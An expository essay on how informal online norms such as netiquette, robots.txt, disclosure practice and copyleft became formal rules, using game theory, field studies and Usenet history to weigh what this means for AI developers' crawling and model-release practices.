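# Informal community norms as a precursor to formal rules for AI conduct

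## What an informal norm is, and how it can become a rule

An informal norm is a shared rule of conduct that people follow and enforce among themselves, without a court or regulator. Standing in line and leaving a tip are examples. In the 1980s and 1990s, when hardly any statute mentioned computer networks, informal norms governed much of what people did on them, including what they posted to discussion groups, which pages their programs fetched from other people's websites, how they handled security flaws they found, and on what terms they shared source code. When legislators and judges later addressed these matters, they often found a working rule already in place.

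Artificial intelligence is in a similar period now. Much of what restrains companies when they collect web pages for training or decide how to release a new model began as voluntary practice, and some of it is still voluntary. The older cases have run long enough to show what happens when people break such norms. Some norms survived and others did not, depending on six conditions, including continuing dealings between the parties and a fallback in technology or law.

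### Norms, rules and habits

Restaurant bills and tips are the usual illustration of the difference between formal rules and informal norms. Major (2000), in *Norm Origin and Development in Cyberspace*, an early legal study of norms online, points out that the law requires a diner to pay the bill, while only custom requires the tip. The bill falls under a formal rule, meaning one that a court, regulator or contract can enforce. The restaurant can sue a diner who leaves without paying, but a waiter can do little about a missing tip.

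Soft law falls between informal norms and formal rules. It consists of written commitments, codes and standards that carry no legal penalty of their own. Much of Britain's Highway Code, the official guide for road users, works this way. Ignoring one of its "should" rules is not in itself an offence, but a court may count it against a driver after a crash.

A norm is formal if some outside authority can compel people to follow it. Writing a norm down does not make it formal. *Netiquette Guidelines* (Hambridge, 1995) gives pages of advice on e-mail manners, including keeping signatures to four lines at most, but opens with a notice that the memo "does not specify an Internet standard of any kind." Some social rules, such as which side of the road to drive on, also appear in law, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) observes, but a rule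 can shape behaviour without anyone codifying it.

A defector gains by breaking a norm that others keep. Someone who jumps a queue, for example, gains only because everyone else is still queueing. Similarly, someone who drops a wrapper saves a walk to the bin, and the whole street has to put up with the litter. Major applies this idea to spam, whose senders get all of the benefit and pay a fraction of the expense.

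A sanction is any penalty that others impose on someone who breaks a norm, from a complaint to exclusion, blocking or a lawsuit. People make nasty comments to a queue-jumper, and neighbours gossip about a man who has not mowed his lawn for three weeks. *The Law and Economics of Internet Norms* (Lemley, 1998) lists "flaming", a barrage of angry messages, among the ways early internet users punished offenders. People can also sanction themselves. Major uses the term internalisation for accepting a norm so deeply that one feels guilty about breaking it even when nobody is watching.

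Major, following the legal scholar Robert Cooter, distinguishes habits from obligations. A man who takes off his hat in a furnace room because he is hot is following a habit, and nobody minds if he keeps it on. Taking it off in church is an obligation, and somebody will mind if he doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) makes the same point with tooth-brushing, which millions of people do every morning, but not because others do it. One account it surveys, by Brennan and colleagues, treats accountability as the distinguishing mark of a norm, since people who share a norm feel entitled to praise and blame one another over it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri adds that people prefer to follow a norm if they expect others to follow it and also think that others believe they ought to. On that view, each visible breach that goes unpunished weakens both beliefs.

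A norm also differs from a technical barrier, because people can breach a norm. A sign asking visitors to keep off the grass does not physically stop them, as a wall would. People lose track of this distinction online, where a request and a lock may both be a few lines of text on a server. A file that asks automated visitors to stay away is a request, while a password prompt is a barrier, though perhaps an imperfect one.

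Nobody can repeal a norm on a given date, the way a legislature repeals a statute. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that a norm exists to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how often people follow it and how often they punish those who do not. Norms can also fade or flip quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is smoking in public without asking, which went from ordinary to unacceptable with no single moment of decision.

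### Four norms from the early internet

Netiquette, short for network etiquette, covered manners and the fair use of shared capacity on e-mail and Usenet, a set of discussion groups relayed between computers. Schwarz (1982) posted one of the first written lists of its rules, *Emily Post for Usenet*, named after an American authority on manners. A revision by Schwarz (1983) added a rule against advertising. In 1997 Nevada became the first US state to put such a rule into law, according to *State Laws Fail to Suppress Spam* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2003).

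Robots.txt is a text file in which a website's owner says which pages crawlers may fetch. Crawlers are programs that fetch web pages in bulk, originally for search indexes and now also for AI training. Martijn Koster, a webmaster, drafted the standard after crawlers overwhelmed his site, and crawler developers agreed on a text on 30 June 1994. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) describes the standard as "not enforced by anybody." In May 2000, an early American court order to discuss robots.txt, *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (Whyte, 2000), barred an auction-search company's crawler from eBay.

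Responsible disclosure, which specialists now mostly call coordinated vulnerability disclosure, means telling the maker of a product about a security flaw first and publishing only after a fix or a deadline. By June 2000, software vendors were already invoking an "unwritten" standard of advance notice. Their complaints prompted a security researcher using the pseudonym rain forest puppy to post a concrete version, *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000). A 2016 French law gave some protection to people who report flaws in good faith to the state's cybersecurity agency. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by requiring manufacturers to have a disclosure policy by December 2027, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*.

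Open-source licences let anyone read, change and share a program's source code. Some add copyleft, a condition that anyone who distributes the software, changed or not, must pass on the source code under the same terms. Richard Stallman, the American programmer who began the free-software movement, published the first version of the GNU General Public License, the best-known copyleft licence, in 1989. A Munich court enforced the licence in 2004.

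| Norm | First written down | An early meeting with law | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netiquette | 1982 | 1997, Nevada statute on e-mail advertising | 15 |
| Robots.txt | 1994 | 2000, US court order in eBay's favour | 6 |
| Responsible disclosure | 2000 | 2016, French statute on good-faith reports | 16 |
| Copyleft | 1989 | 2004, Munich court ruling | 15 |

These dates are less exact than the table suggests. People who found security flaws were arguing about advance notice well before 2000, Stallman had attached copyleft terms to individual programs since the mid-1980s, and American courts were hearing disputes over bulk e-mail by 1996. Even so, the delay was around fifteen years in three of the four cases. It was shorter for robots.txt, probably because eBay needed no new statute. Its lawyers could rely on the much older claim of trespass, and the judge accepted that a company may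 exclude others from its computers much as it may exclude them from its premises. Copyleft also differs from the other cases, because copyright law supported it from the start and the fifteen years were the time it took to be tested in court.

### How a norm becomes formal

An informal norm can turn into something enforceable by several routes:

- A legislature copies it into a statute.
- A court treats it as evidence of what reasonable conduct would have been.
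- A court enforces it as a term of a contract, whether the contract mentions it or merely implies it.
- A standards body, an organisation that publishes technical specifications, writes it down in exact form.
- A regulation refers to that standard, so that firms follow the standard in order to obey the regulation.
- A government makes it a condition of purchase, so that a firm must keep the norm to win public contracts.

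The idea that law can grow out of practice is much older than the internet. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart noted that some legal systems recognise customary practices as law even though no sovereign created them, according to Pomona College's course notes on Hart.

An informal norm tends to change when it becomes a formal rule. Usenet's norm prohibited advertising, apart from informative announcements in the proper groups. The Nevada Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 13* (1997) was less strict. It allowed strangers to send advertisements by e-mail as long as each one was recognisable as an advertisement and gave the sender's name and address and a way to decline more. Recipients of e-mail that didn't meet these conditions could claim $10 a message, or actual damages if those were greater.

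Contracts can bring a norm into court with less change, because the judge looks to the community's own practice. Samson's *127623 Ontario Inc. v. Nexx Online Inc* summarises a 1999 Canadian decision about a web-hosting contract in which customers promised to follow "generally accepted 'Netiquette'." The judge found that bulk commercial e-mail breached it. Burke's comment on the ruling, *Litigation Update Spam*, notes that it left open the harder question of whether a contract without such a clause would contain an implied duty to follow netiquette.

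A standards body can formalise a norm without giving it the force of law. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) recounts that developers had interpreted robots.txt somewhat differently for twenty-five years because it was not an official standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical specifications, made it one in September 2022 with *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022). The standard uses capitalised commands, so a crawler that successfully downloads the file "MUST follow the parseable rules." But "must" here only defines what it takes to conform to the standard. Ignoring the file does not in itself break the law, and *Robots Exclusion Protocol* states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization." The informal norm of 1994 is now soft law, and it would take a statute, a contract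 or a judge to make it legally binding.

Scholars disagree about whether law should defer to norms at all. Those in favour like that norms emerge from the people concerned, with no central author. Lemley, in an essay he calls a polemic, gives reasons for doubt. Norms change over time, so a court that fixes one in a ruling may preserve a custom its community has dropped. Newcomers may not understand or follow them. A group's norms also need not account for externalities, the harms to people outside the group. Lemley acknowledges that he does not weigh these faults against those of public law, so his essay is more a list of hazards than a verdict. Externalities are the most serious of these hazards for AI, because a custom about when to release a model may suit every developer and still leave the public bearing the risk.

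### Which AI conduct is in question

AI developers, the companies and laboratories that train AI models, send out crawlers to gather text for training, a use for which the 1994 robots.txt file was not designed. They also decide when to release a model, to whom, and what to publish about its tests and dangers. The release decision matters most for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall the copies. The newest kind of conduct is that of AI agents, systems that take actions such as browsing, writing code or posting with little step-by-step direction. People now send agents to shop on websites, submit changes to volunteer software projects and post in online communities, all places whose customs developed among humans.

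Norms for AI came before laws partly because, as on Usenet, the conduct existed before anyone had drafted a law about it. Older cases suggest that a gap of a decade or more would be ordinary, but AI has moved too fast for a wait that long to be comfortable. Some laws have begun to arrive, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which puts duties on developers of general-purpose models. But for crawlers, millions of websites already used a norm that was free to adopt and familiar to engineers who had worked on search. For model releases, there were few existing norms to draw on. Developers knew more about their unreleased models than any official did, and they wrote their own practices, some of which later became published commitments.

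On Usenet in 1982, the person who broke a rule was the person who typed the message. Norms work partly through guilt and embarrassment, which a crawler that skips robots.txt does not feel, so any restraint has to come from the engineers and companies that build and run it, or from sanctions that reach them.

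## Why a norm can hold without a court

Following a norm usually means giving something up. A good neighbour pays to mend a fence, and a company whose crawler obeys robots.txt goes without pages it would like to have. If no court will punish a breach, it isn't obvious why self-interested people or companies would keep complying. One answer from game theory depends on the parties meeting again, and fieldwork among ranchers and herders supports much of it. Laboratory experiments and a disappointing industry programme help explain the rest, particularly who punishes breaches and what happens when nobody does.

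### Meeting again

Two traders swap sealed parcels every week, and each can fill the parcel honestly or send rubbish. If both are honest, each gains 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the honest trader gets nothing. In a single exchange, cheating earns more points whatever the other trader does: 5 instead of 3 if the other is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. So both cheat and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod (1981), in *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, studied whether players who meet repeatedly can escape it without a central authority.

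Suppose each trader is honest until they catch the other cheating, then cheats in every later exchange. Let T be the payoff to a lone cheat (5), R the payoff when both are honest (3) and P the payoff when both cheat (1). Let q be the chance that the victim notices a cheat. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a trader puts on the next exchange compared with this one. d may be low because the trader is impatient or because there may be no next exchange.

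Cheating once brings an extra T − R today. With probability q it also costs R − P in every later exchange. A point is worth d in the next exchange, d² in the one after, and so on, and the series d + d² + d³ + … adds up to d/(1 − d). Honesty therefore pays when

d · q · (R − P) / (1 − d) ≥ T − R

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, both differences equal 2 and the condition shrinks to d ≥ 1/(1 + q). If victims notice every cheat, d must be at least 0.5. If they notice one in ten, it must be about 0.91. If d is simply the chance that the two will trade again, the traders need to expect two exchanges in all in the easy case and eleven in the hard one. A bigger prize for cheating raises the bar further:

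| Extra gain from one breach (T − R) | Lowest d if victims notice every breach | Lowest d if they notice one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points (T = 5) | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 6 points (T = 9) | 0.75 | 0.97 |

The threat in this example is harsh, because one detected cheat ends honest trade for good. If the victim retaliates for only two exchanges and then forgives, honest trade holds only if d is at least 0.62, even when every cheat is detected. If the victim retaliates for only one exchange, no d below 1 is enough.

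Meeting the condition makes lasting honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two traders who each expect the other to cheat will both keep cheating, since neither gains by being the only honest one. The argument also assumes only two traders. With two, a trader who stops cooperating hurts only the cheat, but in a group of twenty, someone who responds to litter by dropping litter also hurts the eighteen people who did nothing wrong.

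### Who pays for punishment

A group therefore needs a way to punish only the offender, and someone has to accept the burden of doing it. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, a look back at his 1986 paper of the same name, Axelrod (2006) explains that he knew two-person games gave only a partial explanation. The 1986 paper contained a simulation called the norms game, which other researchers have rebuilt several times.

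The game has 20 simulated players, each with a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness between 0 and 1. At each turn the program sets at random the chance that each other player will see a breach, and the player breaks the norm if its boldness is higher than that chance. A player who breaks the norm gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 loses 1. Anyone who sees the breach may punish it, which takes 9 points from the offender and 2 from the punisher. After every four rounds the program copies the highest scorers twice, drops the lowest and copies the rest once, with a small rate of random change. If all 20 players break the norm once, each gains 3 points and loses 19, ending with −16. If nobody breaks it, everyone has 0, so every player is better off if the norm holds.

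Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations each, and the norm more or less took hold in only one run. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and the norm almost always collapsed.

The norm collapses because punishing defectors helps everyone, but only the punisher loses points for it. Suppose five players defect and two others see every defection. One of them punishes all five and loses 10 points. The other does nothing and loses nothing, yet benefits just as much if the defectors behave better later. The idle player has the higher score, so the program copies it more often, and vengefulness declines. Once vengefulness is low, a bold player can gain 3 points per defection without fear of punishment, and boldness spreads. Economists call the idle player a second-order free rider, someone who keeps the norm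 but leaves its enforcement to others.

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who see a breach and fail to punish it. *The evolution of metanorms* (Prietula and Conway, 2009) cites sociologist James Coleman's account of London's financial district, where bankers would refuse to deal with anyone who broke the code of ethics, or with anyone who dealt with such a person. In Axelrod's simulation, a bystander punished for ignoring a breach loses 9 points, and the player who punishes the bystander loses 2. With this rule added, all five of his runs ended with the norm in place. He concluded that metanorms could prevent defection "if the initial conditions are favourable enough."

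Galan and Izquierdo ran the simulation for longer and got the opposite result. After 100 generations the norm was nearly always in place, as Axelrod had found, but after a million it had usually collapsed. The norm's own success weakened it. When almost everyone complies, the few remaining breaches are the ones least likely to be seen, so bystanders who fail to punish them are almost never caught. Vengefulness then drifts downwards without disadvantaging anyone, until a bold player appears and goes unpunished.

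Small changes had the same effect. In Axelrod's version, a player can gain at most 3 points a round from defecting but can lose up to 171, and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo thought this unrealistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who is late but seldom at the colleagues who didn't grumble. When they cut the penalty for failing to punish, and the points a player loses by imposing it, to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. Surprisingly, raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10 made the norm hold in almost all runs. More players were tempted to defect, so bystanders who let defections pass were caught more often.

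Prietula and Conway's results were more favorable to Axelrod. In 100 runs of 1,000 generations each, metanorms reliably suppressed defection. This doesn't contradict the earlier collapse, which took something like 300,000 generations with Axelrod's settings, according to *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2010). Runs of 1,000 generations would have missed it. Prietula and Conway also let the willingness to punish bystanders evolve separately from the willingness to punish defectors. The system held, although Axelrod had feared it would unravel without a link between the two. The willingness to punish bystanders settled about 40% lower.

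The norm did much worse between unequal groups. Prietula and Conway set 20 strong players against 10 weak ones. Each defection hurt only the other group, and a weak player's punishment took only 3 points from a strong defector instead of 9. With a single level of vengefulness, neither group kept the norm. With two separate levels, the weak group largely stopped defecting, while the strong group enforced the norm on others but kept defecting as before.

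Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the million-generation test and saw 128 of 1,000 runs collapse, against nearly 70% in Galan and Izquierdo's version. They traced the gap to how many copies the program makes of each player when all the scores are equal. A forecast that depends on such a detail is no guide to how long a real community's norm will last, and nobody knows how many years a generation stands for. The simpler finding from the norms game has held up in every rebuild. If punishing leaves the punisher worse off and nothing makes up for it, people stop punishing and then the norm collapses.

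### Cattle and neighbours in Shasta County

Real communities have found ways to punish norm-breakers without placing much burden on those who do the punishing. The best-known study is by the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who went to rural Shasta County, in northern California, to test an idea of the economist Ronald Coase. Coase had imagined a rancher whose cattle stray into a farmer's crops. He argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two would reach the same efficient arrangement whichever of them the law favoured. Shasta County suited the test because its board of supervisors had changed the liability rule in parts of the county dozens of times since 1945. In "closed range", a cattle owner is liable for any damage the animals do. In "open range", which covers most of the county, the owner is generally not liable for accidental damage on unfenced land.

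*Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) reports that changing the law made no difference to things like the quality of fences. Coase's theorem predicts this because neighbours would bargain around the law, but Ellickson found that most of them ignored it. Nearly all of them held that an owner is responsible for what his cattle do, in open range as much as in closed. The professionals knew the law less well than the ranchers did. Of two local lawyers who kept livestock, one was wrong about which kind of range he lived in and the other didn't know.

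A second norm is that people should put up with small losses. The victim of a trespass telephones the animal's owner, who collects it and apologises. Ranchers often feed a neighbour's stray for weeks or months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, and almost never send a bill. They can do this because they also deal with each other over water, fences and the volunteer fire department, and they keep a rough mental account of who owes whom. One man lost six or seven tons of hay, worth $300 to $500, to another's cattle. He turned down an offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the cattle owner in his debt.

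Residents respond in stages to people who fall too far behind. They start with gossip and measured retaliation, then report the offender to county officials, then ask for compensation, and sue only as a last resort. Gossip takes almost no effort, which does much to solve the problem that made the norm collapse in the norms game. It also helps that cattle carry brands, so a victim usually knows whose animal it is. In the repeated game, both d and q are high.

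Social pressure did not work on one rancher, whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. He didn't care when his neighbours complained about his loose cattle. They then went to the county cattlemen's association, guessing that he would mind what other large ranchers thought, but he didn't. The association's president remarked that Ellis, after ten years, had not been in the county "all that long." Residents eventually petitioned the county to close the range, and they lost. Ellickson also noticed that ranchers who let their herds roam the mountains in summer were less careful about the norms in general. He attributed this to their shorter and more limited ties with the people who encountered their cattle.

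Ellickson himself lists the study's limits. He held 73 interviews, only 28 of them with landowners. He sought out people who had been involved in disputes, and thought they were probably older and better off than average. He suspected a few of embellishing their stories. He cross-checked their accounts against court files, aerial photographs and interviews with 50 judges, lawyers, officials and others, some of whom were also landowners.

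In his 1991 book, *Order without Law*, Ellickson generalised the findings into the hypothesis that members of a close-knit group develop norms that maximise their joint welfare in everyday dealings. He called a group close-knit if informal power is spread widely among its members and news of their conduct travels easily. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of the book, contrasts the findings with legal centralism, the belief that the state is the basis of political organisation and that law forms a single hierarchy of norms. It also notes that Ellickson in places suggests the law does affect informal order. The hypothesis applies only where members share power widely, and in the simulations a norm between unequal groups ended up serving the stronger one. Even if the hypothesis is right, it covers only members' welfare, and the norms can still harm people outside the group.

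### Monitors who keep half the fine

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, asked the same question about shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation channels. Ostrom (2000), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, begins with the economist Mancur Olson. Olson had argued in 1965 that self-interested people won't contribute to a shared good unless their group is quite small or something such as coercion makes them. In her 1990 book, *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom collected cases in which villagers had managed a common resource for generations, along with cases in which they had failed. She drew eight design principles from the successes:

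- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules fit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to what they put in.
- Most of those affected can take part in changing the rules.
- Monitors watch the resource and its users, and either answer to the users or are users themselves.
- Sanctions start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
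- Outside governments let users make their own rules.
- Larger systems organise these tasks in layers, from local to regional.

One of Elinor Ostrom's examples is the Swiss village of Törbel, where a 1517 rule barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The rule was clear, and anyone could check compliance by counting cows and haystacks. Punishing others lowered a player's own score in Axelrod's simulation, but the Törbel official who fined violators kept half the money.

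Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found Ostrom's principles well supported. But the communities in her book ranged from about 50 to 15,000 people. Most members could expect their grandchildren to use the same meadow or canal, so it is much harder to say what the principles imply for strangers.

### Punishing strangers, and not punishing at all

For *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 students in groups of four strangers and gave each student 20 units of money. A student could keep the money or pay some into a common project. Each unit paid in returned 0.4 units to every member, so the group received 1.6 units in total but the contributor lost 0.6. Each student ended up with 32 units if all four gave everything, compared with 20 if they all kept their money. The researchers reshuffled the groups after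 every round so that no two people met twice, which removed any reason to build a reputation.

In some rounds, students could also pay to punish one another, and each unit spent took three from the person punished. Giving rose when punishment was allowed and fell when it was not. By the sixth round, about four in ten students contributed everything when they could punish, while nearly six in ten contributed nothing when they could not. 84% of the students punished someone at least once, although they could never gain from it. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free riders.

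So people will pay to punish even though the theory predicts they won't, at least when the price is low and they know exactly who gave what. The experimenters set both conditions. But punishment doesn't always help. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities around the world. In some cities, students also punished generous contributors, often apparently in revenge, and contributions hardly rose.

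Companies are a harder case than students, because a trade association is reluctant to fine its own members. The standard example is Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that the American chemical industry's association adopted in the late 1980s, after the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to principles and codes of practice, but the programme had no outside checks or explicit penalties for falling short.

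In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the federal government's inventory of toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies. Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, and members improved no faster than the rest, perhaps more slowly. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used different methods and estimated that plants owned by members raised their pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

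The firms in Responsible Care had continuing dealings, a written code, and a shared interest in the industry's name, but no one was willing to penalize a bad member. Outsiders couldn't easily tell diligent members from careless ones, so a careless firm got the same credit for membership while spending less. This makes the program an awkward precedent for any industry that writes its own safety promises.

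### Should courts defer to online norms?

In the 1990s some scholars thought the internet could govern itself, as the residents of Shasta County had. David Johnson and David Post argued that law depends on territory while online dealings cross borders freely, so governments are badly placed to write the rules. They proposed treating the network as a place of its own, where separate communities would make their own rules and run their own courts. Their model was the law merchant, the body of custom that medieval traders enforced in private tribunals.

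Lemley distinguishes this from milder kinds of deference. A judge may look to custom only to work out what an ambiguous contract meant. Some judges go further and let private agreements displace ordinary legal rules. Johnson and Post wanted the network's norms to replace public law almost entirely. Lemley has general worries about outdated customs and harm to outsiders, as well as several specific objections.

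Scale is one limit on informal norms. Nearly all the evidence that norms hold without a court comes from small, stable groups such as ranchers and diamond merchants. The internet, by contrast, grew from under a million scientists to more than a hundred million people "from all walks of life." Shunning works on people who value the group's company, but it has little effect on a loner or someone passing through.

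A claimed custom may also belong to only one side. Software companies used to put licence terms inside the box, and about two-thirds of software-licensing lawyers in a 1995 survey believed that these terms would govern a dispute. Most courts that had ruled on the question disagreed, and buyers generally thought they had simply bought a program. Lemley thinks there was no norm here for a court to defer to.

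Johnson and Post's smaller communities would solve the problem of scale, but Lemley thinks they would increase the harm to outsiders. He imagines a group that believes in free copying and shares copies of Microsoft's Windows 98. If a court honoured the group's norm, Microsoft would be harmed by a rule it never accepted. He compares this to a norm among bank robbers that permits theft. Expulsion from such a group is also a weak threat, because members can leave with a click. Being expelled from the whole network is a serious threat, but it also hurts everyone who wanted to reach the person expelled.

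Lemley then asks who would enforce the norms, and he finds problems with every candidate. Volunteers with blocking tools are accountable to nobody. Judges may misread a community they don't belong to, and some trade customs work only because the parties assume no court will enforce them. Software applies rules rigidly, so a copy-protection system also blocks copying that the law allows. He concludes that judges are probably the least bad option.

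Lemley goes furthest on robots.txt, writing that crawlers site owners object to have no incentive to respect the file, so "the only ones who respect it are the ones who aren't causing problems anyway." This is too strong. The operators whose crawlers overwhelmed Koster's site before 1994 were mostly careless rather than hostile, and a shared signal is what a careless but willing operator needs. But Lemley is right that such a signal does nothing to stop a determined defector. He quotes the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who similarly wrote that customs may arise without the law, but "legal force may be necessary to maintain them against systematic defection."

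Later events have supported Lemley more than Johnson and Post, since national courts and legislatures did extend their authority online. But nearly all his examples are norms that failed, and he didn't try to explain the ones that were working when he wrote.

### Six conditions

The following list combines these authors' findings, though none of them gives it in exactly this form. The conditions can partly make up for one another. In the repeated game, for instance, parties who expect many more dealings can tolerate poorer detection of violations.

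1. Continuing dealings between the parties. The repeated game needs d to be above a threshold, and Ellickson found the least scrupulous ranchers among those with the shortest ties to the people their cattle bothered. Epstein, too, would have courts enforce customs only between parties who deal with each other repeatedly and reciprocally.
2. Violations that can be seen and traced. When detection falls from every breach to one in ten, the required d rises from 0.5 to 0.91. Cattle brands and Ostrom's monitors keep detection high.
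3. Sanctions someone can afford to apply. Axelrod's norms game fell apart for lack of them, and Responsible Care did without. Gossip in Shasta County is cheap, Törbel paid its enforcers, and Fehr and Gächter's students could take away three units for the price of one.
4. A small gain from defecting. This is T − R in the formula, and what matters is its size relative to the likely penalty. Galan and Izquierdo found that a larger temptation could help a norm to survive, but in a game where the possible penalties were many times larger than the prize.
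5. A clear rule. Ostrom's successful villages knew who could use what, and Törbel's limit came down to counting cows. The dispute over licence terms inside software boxes, as Lemley describes it, is what happens when two sides hold different rules and each takes its own for the custom.
6. A fallback in technology or law. Some defectors don't care what anyone thinks of them, as Ellis's neighbours found, and a norm needs something behind it that works on them anyway. It may be a court, as Epstein had in mind, or a technical barrier that the defector can't get past.

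## Netiquette: enforcement by complaint, exclusion and blocking

No one owned or ran Usenet as a whole. Each participating university, laboratory or company kept its own copy of the discussion groups on a computer called a news server. When someone posted an article, the local server stored it and passed it to a few neighbouring servers, which passed it on to theirs, until thousands of machines held a copy. An administrator at each site decided which groups to carry and whose articles to accept.

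*How to Use USENET Effectively* (Bishop, 1986), a guide for new users, explained that nobody could give orders to the whole network. A site joined Usenet by finding one existing site that would exchange articles with it, and dropped out when no site would do so any more. One volunteer circulated a list of active newsgroups, which most administrators used because it saved them work, but anyone who disliked a change could ignore it.

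The only real power on Usenet was therefore the power to refuse service, and administrators held nearly all of it. They could close a user's account or stop accepting articles from a neighbouring site. Ordinary users could only complain to the offender or the offender's administrator and hope that somebody acted. Administrators had a reason to act because their sites paid the phone bills. Most sites in 1986 exchanged articles over dial-up lines, and as traffic grew, some dropped groups or sent news only at night. Bishop thought Usenet might collapse under the volume.

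### What netiquette asked

Many of the rules were meant to save capacity. Bishop told readers to keep each article's distribution narrow, since, for example, nobody in Korea would want to buy a 1972 Toyota in Hackensack, New Jersey. An article that suited several groups was to be cross-posted, or sent to all of them in a single posting, because newer newsreading programs then showed it to each reader only once, while separate copies appeared in every group. Announcing a product or service more than once was "flatly forbidden", and Bishop warned that other sites might cut off the poster's access. Other rules concerned manners, such as not posting while angry or drunk and not correcting strangers' spelling in public.

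Hambridge's 1995 guidelines (RFC 1855) combined this advice with rules for e-mail. They advised people to know their audience before posting, since some groups welcomed advertising and others "abhorred" it. They also warned that sending an advertisement to every group would "pretty much guarantee your loss of connectivity." The document set no standard and bound nobody, so this warning was a prediction about how administrators would behave.

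*DON'T SPEW* (Hambridge and Lunde, 1999), a follow-up known as RFC 2635, dealt only with spam, meaning unsolicited bulk messages. Hambridge and Lunde estimated that an American firm paid about $1 to advertise to one person by post and about a hundredth of a cent by e-mail. At those prices, an advertiser who makes $20 on each sale needs 50,000 buyers to cover the cost of a million letters, but only five to cover a million e-mails. Recipients bore most of the cost of the e-mails, in connection charges, disk space and time.

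### How newcomers learned, and when that stopped working

Hambridge advised people to read a group for one to two months before posting. Newcomers learned the rules by watching, by reading lists of frequently asked questions, and by getting told off. The hardest time was the start of the academic year. Bishop noted that crowds of new students arrived then and asked questions that others had already answered thousands of times. But the crowd came only once a year, so the regulars had months to teach it. University administrators could also close a student's account, which the student would usually need for several more years.

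In 1993 and 1994 commercial services, above all America Online (AOL), opened Usenet to home subscribers, and newcomers began arriving all year round. Longtime users called this the September that never ended, and they could no longer correct newcomers as fast as they arrived. The new users' administrators worked for companies that lost a paying customer whenever they closed an account. Major describes the internet's early population as a "somewhat offbeat, yet homogeneous" culture of scientists and academics, and that description no longer fitted by the mid-1990s. Most accounts of the decline come from longtime users, who were not neutral about it, but Hambridge wrote the 1995 guidelines because new users had not grown up with the network and didn't know its culture.

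### From rebuke to blocklist

The mildest sanction was a rebuke, either by private mail or in a flood of angry messages ("flames"). In 1986 Bishop advised readers to write to the offender and, if that failed, to skip articles posted under that person's name. He told them not to blame the poster's employer or the computer's owner.

Users later complained to the company that gave the offender access, because it could close the account. This worked when the company cared and the complainer could tell where the message came from, but by 1999 neither was certain. Hambridge and Lunde wrote that for a large proportion of spam, complaining to the apparent source had little effect, because senders ran their own systems or forged the headers that record a message's route.

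Cancelling went further because it removed the message itself. Usenet's software let authors withdraw an article by sending a cancel message, which other servers processed automatically. Servers did not reliably verify who had sent the cancel message, so volunteers could delete other people's articles by posing as the authors. Hambridge's guidelines told users never to cancel anyone else's articles and disapproved of forgery, so volunteers who did this to enforce another norm violated both guidelines.

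Other users accepted this mainly because the volunteers kept to a narrow rule. They cancelled by quantity, whatever the message said, announced what they had cancelled, and marked their cancels so that any administrator could opt out of them. In a straw poll in December 1994, as many as 90% of participants in the administrators' newsgroups thought it justified to cancel mass postings even when the sender had tailored each copy to its group. To measure quantity, volunteers used the Breidbart Index. If a sender posts several copies of an article, and copy number *i* goes to nᵢ groups at once, then

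BI = √n₁ + √n₂ + √n₃ + …

A score near 20 usually led somebody to cancel all the copies. One article cross-posted to nine groups scores 3, while nine separate copies in nine groups score 9, because separate copies take up more storage and cause more annoyance. Hambridge and Lunde say the volunteers deliberately kept the measure somewhat fuzzy so that nobody could post just under the limit.

If a provider ignored complaints about its customers, administrators could impose a "Usenet Death Penalty" on the whole provider. The Jargon File's *Usenet Death Penalty* distinguishes a passive version, in which administrators drop all posts from the offending site, from an active one, in which volunteers cancel them. In practice, the penalty enforced a metanorm, a norm that those who fail to punish violations should be punished themselves.

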